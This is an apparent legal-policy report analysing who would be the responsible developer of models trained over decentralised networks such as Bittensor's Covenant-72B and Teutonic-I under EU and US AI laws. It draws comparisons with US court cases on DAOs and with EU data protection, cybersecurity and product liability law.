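Accounts of Covenant-72B give quite different numbers of participants. Clark reported about 20, while other accounts mention about 70. Both figures are right, because they measure different things. Lidin and colleagues give the following numbers:

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Maximum number of updates chosen in one round | 20 |
| Average number chosen per round | 16.9 |
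| Average number of participants submitting updates | 24.4 |
| Different ID numbers over the whole run | At least 70 |

About 20 participants therefore contributed at any one time, but the group changed during the run. Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound because an ID number can pass from one owner to another, but the number of people could be lower because the same owner could register more than once. A regulator couldn't determine how many people or companies took part just by counting the IDs on the blockchain.

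The rejected updates also make the compute harder to count. On average, 7.5 of the 24.4 participants in a round did work that never entered the model. If the published token total leaves out this work, including it could raise the compute by up to 44%. Rejected updates resemble both discarded synthetic data, which the European Commission counts, and failed experiments, which it does not.

Covenant AI also could not measure the number of tokens exactly, because participants sent only their updates and could change their own software. These uncertainties don't affect Covenant-72B's position, because the usual formula gives about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, almost five times the EU's threshold of 10²³. They would be a serious problem for a run close to the EU's higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

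### Covenant AI as the developer

Covenant AI is the most likely provider of Covenant-72B under the AI Act. It designed and directed the run, and the model card by Lidin and colleagues is hosted under an account called 1Covenant. The model came out after the duties for new models began, so it has no grace period. The company may have placed it on the market when it published the first checkpoint, before the final release.

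Covenant AI would struggle to argue that it had no commercial activity, because it was hiring engineers, building a service for renting computing power and operating subnets that received tokens from the network. Its legal form is less clear. The progress report calls it "a community", but news reports call it a company. If it has no legal form, the Commission could treat it as an "other body" or treat its founder, Sam Dare, as the developer.

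The duties are light because Covenant AI released the weights under the Apache licence and can probably use the open-source exemptions. Most of the training text came from DCLM, a public collection of web pages, so the required summary of the training content should be fairly easy to write. But the summary might be incomplete, because a participant could add its own text without telling anyone. The payment system rewards useful updates, and Lidin and colleagues noted in 2025 that participants in such systems may vary the data they train on.

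The provider of a systemic-risk model, however, must protect its weights from theft. Covenant AI could not have done this without changing how its run worked, because every participant received a complete and current copy of the model. It could, for example, have given each machine only a piece of the model, as Pluralis did.

The two state laws would apply only if the run were about 210 times larger. Covenant AI would then clearly have "initiated" the training, but California's definition also requires a developer to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. On the narrowest reading, Covenant AI used only the operations for the fine-tuning it ran off the network, which took about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a little over 1% of the total.

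The better argument is that Covenant AI used the participants' machines as a customer uses a cloud service. The machines' owners ran its training plan on its timetable and received payment for it. This comparison is stronger than it would be for ten universities that share the decisions. It isn't perfect, because the owners could alter their software or leave at any time, and their pay came from the network, not from Covenant AI's own accounts.

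### The network, the machine owners and the token holders

Bittensor itself is a poor candidate to be the developer. A blockchain is software and records, so a regulator would have to identify the people or bodies that control it, such as the Opentensor Foundation. The network helped coordinate the machines and paid their owners, but the foundation did not release Covenant-72B under its own name. Under the state laws, paying people who train a model is also different from starting the training and using the compute.

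The machine owners did almost all of the calculations, but they are contributors because they did not choose the design or release the model. Payment alone does not make them providers under the AI Act. They are also unlikely to be frontier developers under California law. If 20 participants shared a run of 10²⁶ operations equally, each would perform 5 × 10²⁴, a twentieth of California's threshold.

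New York's group definition is a greater risk for the machines' owners. The Attorney General could argue that owners whose machines merge their work every 20 minutes belong to a "group of persons acting in concert". The owners could reply that they were competing for the same reward and merely sold computing power. Their reply seems stronger, because under the Attorney General's reading almost any paid supplier could become a frontier developer.

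Owners are also not completely anonymous. Each participant needed a Cloudflare account, so a regulator might obtain a customer's details from Cloudflare. But those details would identify only the account holder, who might be using a false name.

Token holders are the furthest from the training. They can support a validator with their tokens and so influence whose scores count. They also pay for the work indirectly, because the network rewards participants with new tokens, which reduce existing holders' share. But buying a token is neither developing a model nor using computing power. In cases involving Ooki DAO and Lido DAO, US courts have allowed claims to proceed that treat some token holders as members of the group they help to govern. Such a claim here would first have to show that the group was the developer.

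| Party | AI Act, for Covenant-72B | State laws, if the run had passed 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant AI | Likely provider | Likely frontier developer if directing the run counts as using its compute |
| Bittensor | Not the provider | Unlikely, unless those who control it also directed the training |
| Machine owners | Not providers | Not in California if each is below the threshold; some risk in New York |
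| Token holders | Not providers | Very unlikely |

Copying the finished model does not put an outsider on this list. For example, the account facelessyt has uploaded the weights with the model card by Lidin and colleagues, but Covenant AI had already supplied the weights.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, a month after the paper came out, Dare announced that Covenant AI was leaving the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported Dare's allegation that Steeves effectively controlled all three people who jointly held the keys for upgrading Bittensor. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, removing its moderators from community channels and selling tokens to pressure the company.

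Steeves denied having the power to suspend those payments, The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reported the next day. TAO's price fell 15% within two hours of the announcement. Covenant AI also sold $10 million worth of TAO, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Astrid Intelligence, a London-based AI company, gave a similar account without naming the seller, according to Alliance News' *IN BRIEF* (2026).

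The dispute matters to a regulator because it concerns who could have stopped the run. If Dare is right, one person could have cut off the participants' pay, and most of them would presumably have left. A regulator could then have approached that person in an emergency, whereas if Steeves is right, no single person had this power. The power to stop a run does not by itself make anyone the model's developer.

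Leaving the network does not end Covenant AI's duties for the model it released. The company said it would continue its work elsewhere. If it stopped operating, Covenant-72B could end up like BLOOM, with open weights and no maker left to take responsibility for them.

### Who answers for Teutonic-I?

Four days later, Steeves restarted Subnet 3 under the name Teutonic and announced a much larger goal, a model with 1 trillion parameters. TAO Daily reported that Dare still held the key that controls ownership of the subnet, and that Steeves warned people not to buy its token until he and Dare had resolved this. For a time, then, the person running the new training and the person holding the subnet's key were in a public dispute.

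BlockEden.xyz wrote in late April that the 1-trillion-parameter run was about four weeks away, but it does not appear to have taken place by early December. The organisers instead finished a much smaller model in August. Dendrite Holdings' model card, *Teutonic-I 10B*, describes a 70-day competition in which anyone could take the current best model, train it further and submit the result as a challenger. The challenger replaced the champion if it predicted the same sample of text better by a clear margin. The 2,163 contests produced 203 new champions, and the organisers released the 191st.

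The legal developer is harder to identify under this arrangement than in the Covenant run. Covenant AI gave participants a training plan, whereas Teutonic's organisers fixed the model's architecture and the test but let each participant choose the data, hardware and method. The champion's weights came from a chain of earlier winners, each of whom had trained independently.

There are several candidates for the provider:

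- **The organisers.** Steeves and three others are the listed authors of the model's technical report. They set the test and offered the reward, so they could be said to have had the model developed.
- **Dendrite Holdings.** Its account hosts the weights. If it ran the competition or commissioned the model, it has a strong claim to be the provider, but uploading alone would not be enough.
- **The last winner.** This participant produced the final weights, but most of the model's abilities may have come from earlier winners.
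- **All the winners together.** They jointly made the model, but they were rivals and had no common organisation.

The organisers are the best candidate for legal developer. A company that holds a design contest and publishes the winning entry has had that design made, even if it never told the entrants how to work. The release complicates this because its model card lists the Teutonic subnet as the institution, while the account belongs to Dendrite Holdings. If the two are not the same body, the Commission would need to find out who decided to publish the model.

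The Commission could instead treat each winner as having modified the previous champion. If a winner did not know how much compute had already gone into the model, the fallback threshold would apply, and the winner would become a provider only after using about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP itself. Many small improvements could then produce a capable model without any winner crossing the threshold.

It is unknown whether Teutonic-I reaches the EU's threshold of 10²³ FLOP. With 8.6 billion parameters, the model would need about 1.9 trillion training tokens to reach it, but the model card doesn't list total tokens or compute. The threshold is only a guide, however, and the Commission could reasonably consider Teutonic-I general-purpose because it averaged 62.3% across 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B.

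Teutonic-I's provider might be unable to summarise the training content. The organisers have not even named the 12 datasets they used to run the competition, and the participants trained on whatever data they liked. Organisers of a contest with rewards could require each winner to disclose its training data before payment, which would solve much of the problem.

*Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, greyAll's card for the next model, describes a starting file whose weights were still random, with about 110 billion parameters, of which about 7.3 billion are active for each token. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters would matter far more legally, because training it at 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for the state laws to apply.

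### How soon could an internet run reach the thresholds?

Epoch AI's estimate of twentyfold growth a year comes from a 600,000-fold increase in the size of training runs over the internet since 2020. The largest conventional runs were about 1,000 times bigger in December 2025 but were growing only fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that internet runs would keep growing so fast for that long, and did not expect them to catch up this decade.

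The largest active network it found, Covenant AI's, had a throughput of about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At that speed it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in:

10²⁵ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 130 days

Reaching 10²⁶ would take ten times as long, about three and a half years.

The settings that Lidin and colleagues published for the actual run imply a much lower speed. On average, 16.9 participants each contributed about 11.8 million tokens per round, and a round lasted about 21 minutes. For a 72-billion-parameter model, this comes to about 6.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, one-thirteenth of Epoch AI's figure. Rejected updates explain only a small part of the difference. Epoch AI's figure is probably closer to the machines' theoretical maximum.

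| Network speed | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for Covenant AI's network | 130 days | 3.5 years |
| Speed implied by the Covenant run's settings | 4.7 years | 47 years |
| Folding@home at its peak | 48 days | 1.3 years |

Growth also seems to have slowed in 2026. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Another twentyfold increase would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by now. Covenant-72B was within the earlier range, the Pluralis run was much smaller, and Teutonic's organisers have published no total. One large project could change this quickly, but none has appeared.

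Training runs over the internet could fall under the laws before they match those of the largest companies. A network would need about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, which is 13 times Epoch AI's estimate for Covenant AI's network. Epoch AI thought such networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The higher figure comes from a comparison with Bitcoin, for which people have built about $30 billion of infrastructure in the hope of earning tokens. If paid training attracted similar investment, a run above the state thresholds would be realistic.

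The gap to the frontier may also be smaller than a factor of 1,000. According to Kaplan, some Anthropic models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is at most about 200 times Covenant-72B's total. But training over the internet gets less from each operation. Epoch AI notes that going from one node to eight reduces performance as much as losing a third of the compute, and estimates that 10,000 nodes might need six times as much compute for the same result.

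### Accountability and the case for decentralisation

Kryś and colleagues worry about networks that no one could shut down, and see no clear solution yet. Authorities have some leverage over ordinary open models because running them on a large scale takes expensive data centres. They would have much less if strangers could train and run models on their own linked machines without a coordinator. Long (2024), who works at the company Pluralis, raised the same concern in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, and argues that networks of paid participants could gather far more computing power than any single organisation.

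They also worry about "compute structuring", where a developer hides a large run by splitting it among several cloud companies. Each company would see only a modest job, and the jobs would need to communicate only occasionally. INTELLECT-1's nodes worked alone for 38 minutes at a time, and a developer could lengthen the intervals to avoid detection. Splitting a run does not reduce its total compute under the AI Act, but someone would first have to discover that total.

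The Covenant run was far easier to control than this. Covenant AI directed it, a leading validator selected the updates, and all of them passed through Cloudflare's storage. An authority could have approached any of these parties to interrupt the training. Participants already had copies of the weights, so it would have been too late to recall them, but the run would have needed new storage or a new validator to continue. Teutonic depends less on a shared training process, so stopping its organisers would end the contest but would not stop anyone from training the current champion.

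Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralised training. People could own capable models collectively instead of depending on a few companies, which would limit the concentration of power. Owners of private data, such as conversations or readings from cars, could help train a model without handing the data over. Countries could also cooperate while keeping data within their borders. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall, and suggest that governments may not need to intervene if these models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve.

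The evidence for these benefits is still limited. The weights of INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are free for anyone to access, but both models were trained mostly on public text, so they did not test the use of private data. The cost of eight B200 processors also kept most people from joining the Covenant run. Both the benefits and the open access are possible when the organiser has a legal identity. Covenant AI was publicly known and took responsibility for the design and release, and strangers could still join its run without asking.

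## Ooki DAO and Lido DAO: how US courts found a defendant in leaderless networks

Covenant-72B had a company directing its training, so a regulator would know whom to approach first. The people behind a future run might argue that no one is in charge of their network and that no one is responsible for the model. People defending crypto networks have already made this argument in US courts, and federal judges in California rejected it in three cases, at least at an early stage. Those cases concern finance, not AI, but the judges had to decide when a scattered group of software users becomes a legal party.

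The networks in these cases were decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that control software and money through votes, often without registering as a legal entity. Members hold digital tokens that carry voting rights, and programs on a blockchain, called smart contracts, do much of the routine work.

### The lawsuit against Ooki DAO

From 2019, the company bZeroX ran a platform where people could borrow money to bet on cryptocurrency prices. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed the platform to a DAO that later took the name Ooki DAO. They also handed over the administrator keys, which let their holder change the code, pause trading and move users' funds. Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2022).

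Token holders then decided how to use the keys. They usually discussed a proposal on a public forum, then held a non-binding "snapshot" vote followed by a binding one. They voted, for example, to pay theft victims from a treasury of user fees.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 for running an unregistered platform and failing to check customers' identities. The DAO had no address or officers to receive the court papers, so the CFTC sent them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them on its forum. Members discussed the lawsuit on the forum and held a snapshot vote on how to respond.

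Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, argued that the CFTC should have served individual members. As a precaution, Orrick (2022) ordered the agency to serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens. He then ruled that the CFTC had validly served the DAO through its chat box and forum, because California law allows unusual methods that are "reasonably calculated to give actual notice". A training network that recruits volunteers through a chat server would be just as easy to notify.

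### Why Ooki DAO could be sued

The outside groups also argued that Ooki DAO was a technology, so suing it was like suing the internet. Orrick disagreed because people controlled the software. The CFTC could have sued bZeroX for the way it used the administrator keys, so it could also sue the group that took them over.

He treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, which in California is a group of two or more people who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, whether or not they seek a profit. Courts also ask whether the group uses a common name and whether fairness requires treating it as a legal entity. Orrick applied the test as follows:

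- **People.** The token holders were the members.
- **Mutual consent.** They could sell their tokens or give them away if they did not want a role in governing the DAO.
- **Common lawful purpose.** They governed a trading platform, which is legal if the platform follows the rules. The outside groups cited cases in which street gangs had failed this part of the test, but Orrick found the comparison unconvincing.
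- **Name and fairness.** Nobody disputed the name. The platform had allegedly broken federal law, and "someone must be responsible".

A token holder who voted against a proposal, or never voted, still belonged to the association. Orrick reasoned that people held the tokens to have a vote, and nobody had suggested another reason.

He also stressed that a group that can be sued is not necessarily liable. The court would consider separately, later in the case, whether the Commodity Exchange Act, the law the CFTC was enforcing, applied to Ooki DAO.

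### What the default judgment does not prove

That later stage was short because nobody appeared in court for the DAO. Anyone who did would have risked identifying themselves as one of the people responsible. On 8 June 2023, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant fails to respond. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered the removal of the website. According to the CFTC (2023), the order also applied to companies that provided the site's hosting or domain name.

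Judge Orrick found that the Commodity Exchange Act could apply to the DAO because the Act covers "any person" and defines "person" to include associations. But this was a default judgment, in which the judge assumes that the claimant's properly stated allegations are true. No defendant had challenged the evidence, and Orrick declined to adopt the CFTC's proposed findings of fact. The judgment therefore does not establish how the DAO worked or who controlled it.

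The default judgment also did not decide whether individual token holders had to pay, because the CFTC had sued only the group. Legal experts told Blockworks (*Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*) that a default judgment has limited value as precedent. Other courts would not have to follow a district court's decision even after a full trial.

### When every token holder might be a partner

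A lawsuit by users of the same platform put members at greater risk. In November 2021, a hacker sent one of the platform's developers an infected Word document, obtained the developer's keys and stole about $55 million in cryptocurrency. Nineteen users who had lost a total of $1.7 million sued for negligence, arguing that the DAO was a general partnership and that its members were personally liable for the users' losses.

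In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts, so a claimant can recover the full amount from whichever partner has money. However, California law does not make members of a non-profit association liable for its debts merely because they belong to it.

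In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California found it plausible that everyone who held the DAO's tokens was a partner. Holders could propose and vote on changes, and could vote to distribute the treasury among themselves. The defendants argued that these voting rights were narrow and that unlimited liability for every holder would be a radical change in the law.

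The court was unsympathetic because the founders could have registered a company with limited liability but chose not to. It quoted Kistner, who had said on a public call that when regulators asked the project to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do" because the community would own everything.

However, the court dismissed the claim against Leveragebox, a company that allegedly ran one of the trading products at the time of the hack. The users had not alleged that the company held tokens, helped manage the DAO or shared its profits. Important technical work for the network was therefore not enough to make the company a partner in it.

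### Which investors counted as partners in Lido DAO?

A later case, against Lido DAO, used a narrower test. Lido pools customers' Ether, a cryptocurrency, and puts it up as a deposit for computers that check transactions. It keeps 5% of the rewards the computers earn, pays 5% to their operators and gives the rest to its customers. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued the DAO for failing to register the tokens as securities, along with four investment firms as its partners.

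Lido DAO did not respond at first. The judge approved another way to serve it, and the court considered it served as of 27 June 2024, according to *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint*, a notice to the DAO posted on Lido's forum. A company called Dolphin CL then argued in court that Lido was only software and could not be sued.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Chhabria (2024) rejected the argument that Lido was only software. According to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, had a treasury and employed more than 70 people, none of which a program does by itself. Even if anyone could copy the code, Samuels was suing the people who ran this service.

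Samuels did not claim that every token holder was a partner. His theory covered only holders who could "meaningfully participate" in running the business, which in practice meant those with many tokens. The judge compared what Samuels alleged about each investor:

| Investor | Tokens bought | Alleged part in running Lido | Plausibly a partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 100 million, a tenth of the total | Guided Lido's development and contributed research and code | Yes |
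| Andreessen Horowitz | $70 million worth | Said it would take part in governance and gave its view on Lido's priorities | Yes |
| Dragonfly | $25 million worth, then more | Used its votes to approve the sale of more tokens to itself | Yes, but a closer call |
| Robot Ventures | Part of a sale of 30 million | None | No |

Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures but said Samuels could try to bring the firm back into the case if evidence showed it had taken an active part. Dragonfly and Robot Ventures had argued that partners must each have ultimate control of the business. He replied that California law requires only a right to take part in joint management.

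The defendants also pointed out that a partnership normally admits a new partner only if all existing partners agree, whereas anyone could buy Lido's tokens. But this is a default rule, and the founders could have changed it by an unwritten agreement.

The ruling decided only that Samuels's allegations were plausible enough for the case to continue. The parties could then begin discovery, in which they must give each other evidence. That evidence might show that the partnership included just the three founders, or everyone who held a token. The law firm Susman Godfrey asked in January 2025 to become co-lead counsel, according to Law360's list of news about the case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al*.

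### Software that nobody can change

Eight days after the Lido ruling, a federal appeals court ruled more favourably for decentralised software. According to Midpage's case summary, *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), the US Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency harder to trace, because North Korean hackers and others had used it to launder stolen money. The service relied on smart contracts that no one, including their developers, could change any longer.

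The appeals court held that these contracts were not anyone's "property", so the Treasury could not block them under its sanctions powers. The lower court had found that Tornado Cash was an entity, as the law firm BCLP explains in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. The appeals court did not need to decide whether it was one, because its property ruling settled the case, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Treasury Department’s Regulatory Overreach on Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash*. The ruling therefore does not establish that a network without a legal form has no responsible members. Its reach is also limited because many DAOs still have some control over their software, as Ooki's members did.

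Published weights resemble the Tornado Cash contracts in that nobody can change or recall the copies others have downloaded. This would not help a model's makers much, because the AI laws assign duties according to who trained or released the model, and losing control of it afterwards does not change who did that.

The makers would have a better argument if no one could alter or stop the training software itself. Someone would still have launched it and might have "initiated the training" under the state laws. But it would be hard to argue that this person also "used" computing power that strangers supplied later and that nobody could direct.

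### Votes, profits and control in a training network

A volunteer collective could be an unincorporated association, because an association does not need to seek a profit. Early EleutherAI fits the definition well, since its members shared a purpose and released models under a common name. They had no tokens, but the definition does not require any. Judge Orrick cited an earlier case, *Niantic v. Global++*, in which the same court accepted that a group of hackers who made and distributed altered versions of a company's mobile apps could be an association.

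Volunteers who only run a program like CrowdGPT's are harder to classify. They join by choice and want to train the same model, but unlike Ooki's token holders, who could vote, they may never communicate or make a decision together. A court might therefore find that the few people who manage the project are an association and that the volunteers only help them.

Most volunteer groups would not be partnerships, because they do not run a business for profit. The same is true of universities that train a model for research. A paid network such as Bittensor is a more plausible partnership, but its participants have quite different roles:

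- **Covenant AI** could change the training plan and the reward rules, so it had the kind of control that mattered in the Ooki and Lido cases. If it made these decisions alone, a court would not need a partnership theory to identify who was in charge.
- **Machine owners** received payment but had no vote on the model's design. California law presumes that someone who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner, but not if the money is payment for services. Their position is closer to Leveragebox's than to Paradigm's.
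- **Token holders** could influence which validators' scores counted. But many people buy Bittensor's token to speculate on its price, so a judge could not assume, as Orrick did, that they hold it in order to govern. Under the test in the Lido case, only large holders who helped to make decisions about the training would be likely partners.

Even if a group can be sued, the AI law must also apply to it. Ooki DAO fell under the Commodity Exchange Act because that law lists associations as persons. New York's RAISE Act does too, so the Ooki reasoning applies most easily there. The AI Act's phrase "other body" could support a similar argument in Europe, although a European court would not have to follow American cases. SB 53 does not define "person", so California's Attorney General would first have to show that the word includes an association.

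If that argument succeeded, the group could be the frontier developer, as in New York. If the group were also a partnership, any partner might have to pay an entire civil penalty, even one whose machines did only 1% of the training. But penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and joint management does not necessarily give a partner the control that would make the partner's revenue count toward the $500 million threshold.

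### Being sued and writing a safety report

A group may be easy to sue but unable to do a developer's work. The Ooki judgment required a payment, an end to unlawful trading and the removal of a website, which hosting companies could take down without any member's help. A safety report, by contrast, needs people who know how the model was trained. An outsider could test published weights for dangerous abilities, but could not work out from them what data hundreds of contributors had used.

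Lawsuits are also slow compared with the deadlines in AI laws. The CFTC needed about three months to establish that it had served Ooki DAO, and Samuels needed about six to serve Lido. California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives it 72 hours. A group that needs a forum discussion and two votes before it acts could miss both deadlines even if every member wanted to comply.

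Lido shows that a DAO can have the means to comply. It allegedly had employees and about $50 million a year in fees, so it could pay someone to test a model and keep the records. Paradigm, one of its investors, could pay a large judgment, but that would not replace records that nobody made during training.

The threat of personal liability might persuade wealthy members to set up a competent organisation before training starts, but it might also persuade the people who have the records to stay anonymous. Ooki's members discussed the lawsuit in public, yet none came to court to defend the DAO. A law that made every contributor liable could therefore make it harder for a regulator to find the few people able to write the report.

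Registration would reduce this problem. Wyoming lets a DAO become a limited liability company, and Utah also has a law on DAOs, according to JD Supra's *DAO or Dare*. A training network that registered would get the advantages EleutherAI gained by incorporating, but the new company would still need access to the weights and training records, and someone qualified to test the model.

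## How other EU laws assign duties when several parties make one thing

The AI Act is designed to assign the duties for a general-purpose model to one provider. Three other EU laws treat shared work differently. Under data protection law, several parties can be jointly responsible. The Cyber Resilience Act sets lighter duties for organisations that look after open-source software. The new Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim full compensation from any one of several liable parties. These laws already apply to parts of a joint AI project, and legislators could copy their methods in AI law.

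A hypothetical consortium has five members. University A designs a language model, directs the training and publishes the weights and software for free under an open licence. University B chooses the training text, some of which comes from web forums and contains names and personal stories. University C tests the finished model. A foundation donates the computing time, and a start-up hosts the model and sells access to it as a chat service. Under the AI Act, University A is probably the model's provider.

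### Joint controllers of personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most of its duties on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. The definition covers the same kinds of party as the AI Act's definition of a provider, including any "other body". But it adds that a controller may decide "alone or jointly with others", wording that the AI Act lacks.

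Under Article 26 of the GDPR, parties that jointly decide the purposes and means of processing personal data are joint controllers. They must agree on who does what, such as who answers requests to delete data, and tell the people whose data they process the essence of the agreement. Those people can still exercise their rights against any of the controllers. If the processing harms someone, each controller involved is liable for the whole damage unless it proves that it was not responsible in any way. A controller that pays can recover the others' shares from them.

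The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted joint control broadly. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German training academy ran a page on Facebook, which used cookies to collect data about visitors. Although the academy received only anonymous statistics, the Court held it jointly responsible with Facebook, because by creating the page and choosing which audience to measure, it helped decide why and how Facebook processed the data. A joint controller therefore doesn't need access to the personal data. The Court added that joint controllers need not be equally responsible, since they may take part at different stages and to different degrees.

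Under *Fashion ID* (2019), a party can be jointly responsible for only part of what happens to personal data. An online clothing shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The shop was jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. Both cases arose under the GDPR's predecessor, which defined a controller in almost the same way.

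A third ruling, *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), involved something closer to a volunteer project. Members of a religious community took notes about the people they visited while preaching door to door. The Court held that the community could be a joint controller with its members because it organised and encouraged the preaching, even if it never saw the notes. A coordinator that directs volunteers to collect text about people could also be a joint controller.

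In the invented consortium, Universities A and B are joint controllers of the personal data in the training text if they decided together what to collect and why. University C is also a joint controller only if it took part in those decisions. The foundation had no say in the data, so it is not a controller. The start-up is the controller for its customers' conversations, but under the reasoning in *Fashion ID* it is not responsible for the earlier collection of the training text. If the start-up agreed with University A to pass on conversations for further training, the two would probably be jointly responsible for collecting and sending them.

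The start-up's position also depends on whether the model's weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If users could extract someone's details from the model, the start-up might be processing personal data just by hosting it.

Joint control fits a consortium better than the search for a single provider does, because it depends on what each party actually decides. But it can be hard to predict who will count as a joint controller. The Court held in a 2023 case about a Lithuanian contact-tracing app that parties can be joint controllers without an agreement between them, so a university could become one without realising it.

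### Stewards and contributors in the Cyber Resilience Act

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), sets security rules for software and connected devices. It places most of the duties on the manufacturer, a role defined much like that of a provider. Because many companies depend on free software that nobody sells, the CRA also creates a new role, the open-source software steward.

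A steward must be a legal person other than the manufacturer. It must systematically support the development of particular open-source products intended for commercial activities and ensure that those products remain viable. Stewards are typically foundations that host and steer software projects, but a company or university can also qualify. An informal group such as the early EleutherAI could not have been a steward because it was not a legal person.

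The steward has three main duties:

- It must write and follow a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the handling of vulnerabilities.
- It must cooperate with the authorities and give them the policy on request.
- It must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that it is involved in development. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development.

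A steward does not have to certify the product or guarantee that it meets the CRA's security requirements, and it faces no administrative fines for "any infringement" of the CRA. The drafting is slightly inconsistent, because the exemption refers to paragraphs 3 to 9 of the article on penalties, but the fines for failing to report are in paragraph 2. However, the same exemption protects small manufacturers that miss a reporting deadline, and that protection would be pointless if the exemption did not cover paragraph 2.

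Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page by Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, states that "all entities" must now report. This seems too broad, because stewards' reporting duties come from Article 24, which is not among the provisions that the EU applied early. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA* gives the article's start date as 11 December 2027.

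Contributors have no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act for software that is not under their responsibility. The European Commission explained this phrase in guidance of 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software is under the responsibility of those who publish it and have primary control over its development, releases and distribution. People who supply code without controlling releases, plans or governance are contributors. The guidance is not binding, but it gives a test that the Commission's guidelines on AI models lack. Under this test, the coordinator of a joint training run would be responsible for the model, but a volunteer who fixed a fault in the training code would not.

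The CRA also explains in more detail than the AI Act when free software is non-commercial. Regular releases and funding from companies do not by themselves make its supply commercial. A non-profit organisation's development of open-source software is not commercial if the organisation spends all its earnings after costs on non-profit aims. These rules would help a project like Marin, but they apply only "for the purposes of this Regulation", so the Commission would not have to follow them under the AI Act.

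University A is probably the steward of the software it publishes if it keeps supporting that software and expects companies to use it. Universities B and C are contributors unless they share control over releases. The foundation's single gift is unlikely to count as sustained support, though this is less certain for a donor that pays every year. An industry group raised a similar concern in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, objecting that the Commission had not clearly excluded organisations that give only incidental support.

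The start-up has no duties under the CRA if customers use its chat service only through a website. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), which its staff prepared, confirm that a stand-alone hosted service is not a product under the CRA. If the start-up supplies a phone app that depends on its servers, it is the app's manufacturer and already has to report.

It is also unclear whether the CRA covers a file of weights. The CRA defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code", and weights are numbers that code uses. The program that loads and runs the model is certainly software, so University A could be the steward of that program and have no CRA duties for the weights.

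### Who pays when a shared model causes harm?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. It will not cover Apertus 1.5, which came out in July, unless someone substantially modifies the model and supplies it again.

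Software is a product under the directive. According to a recital reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, this includes software used through the cloud, so the start-up's chat service is covered even though it falls outside the CRA. The same recital treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, but does not count information or "the mere source code of software" as products. University A could argue that weights are only information, but that argument is much weaker once a model is running inside a product.

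The directive does not apply to open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, because the legislators did not want to hamper research and innovation, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the defects the software causes in that product.

Suppose the chat service recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, and a customer becomes seriously ill and suffers €300,000 in losses. If a court finds the service defective, the start-up is liable as its manufacturer. If University A published the model outside any commercial activity, the customer cannot claim from the university under the directive.

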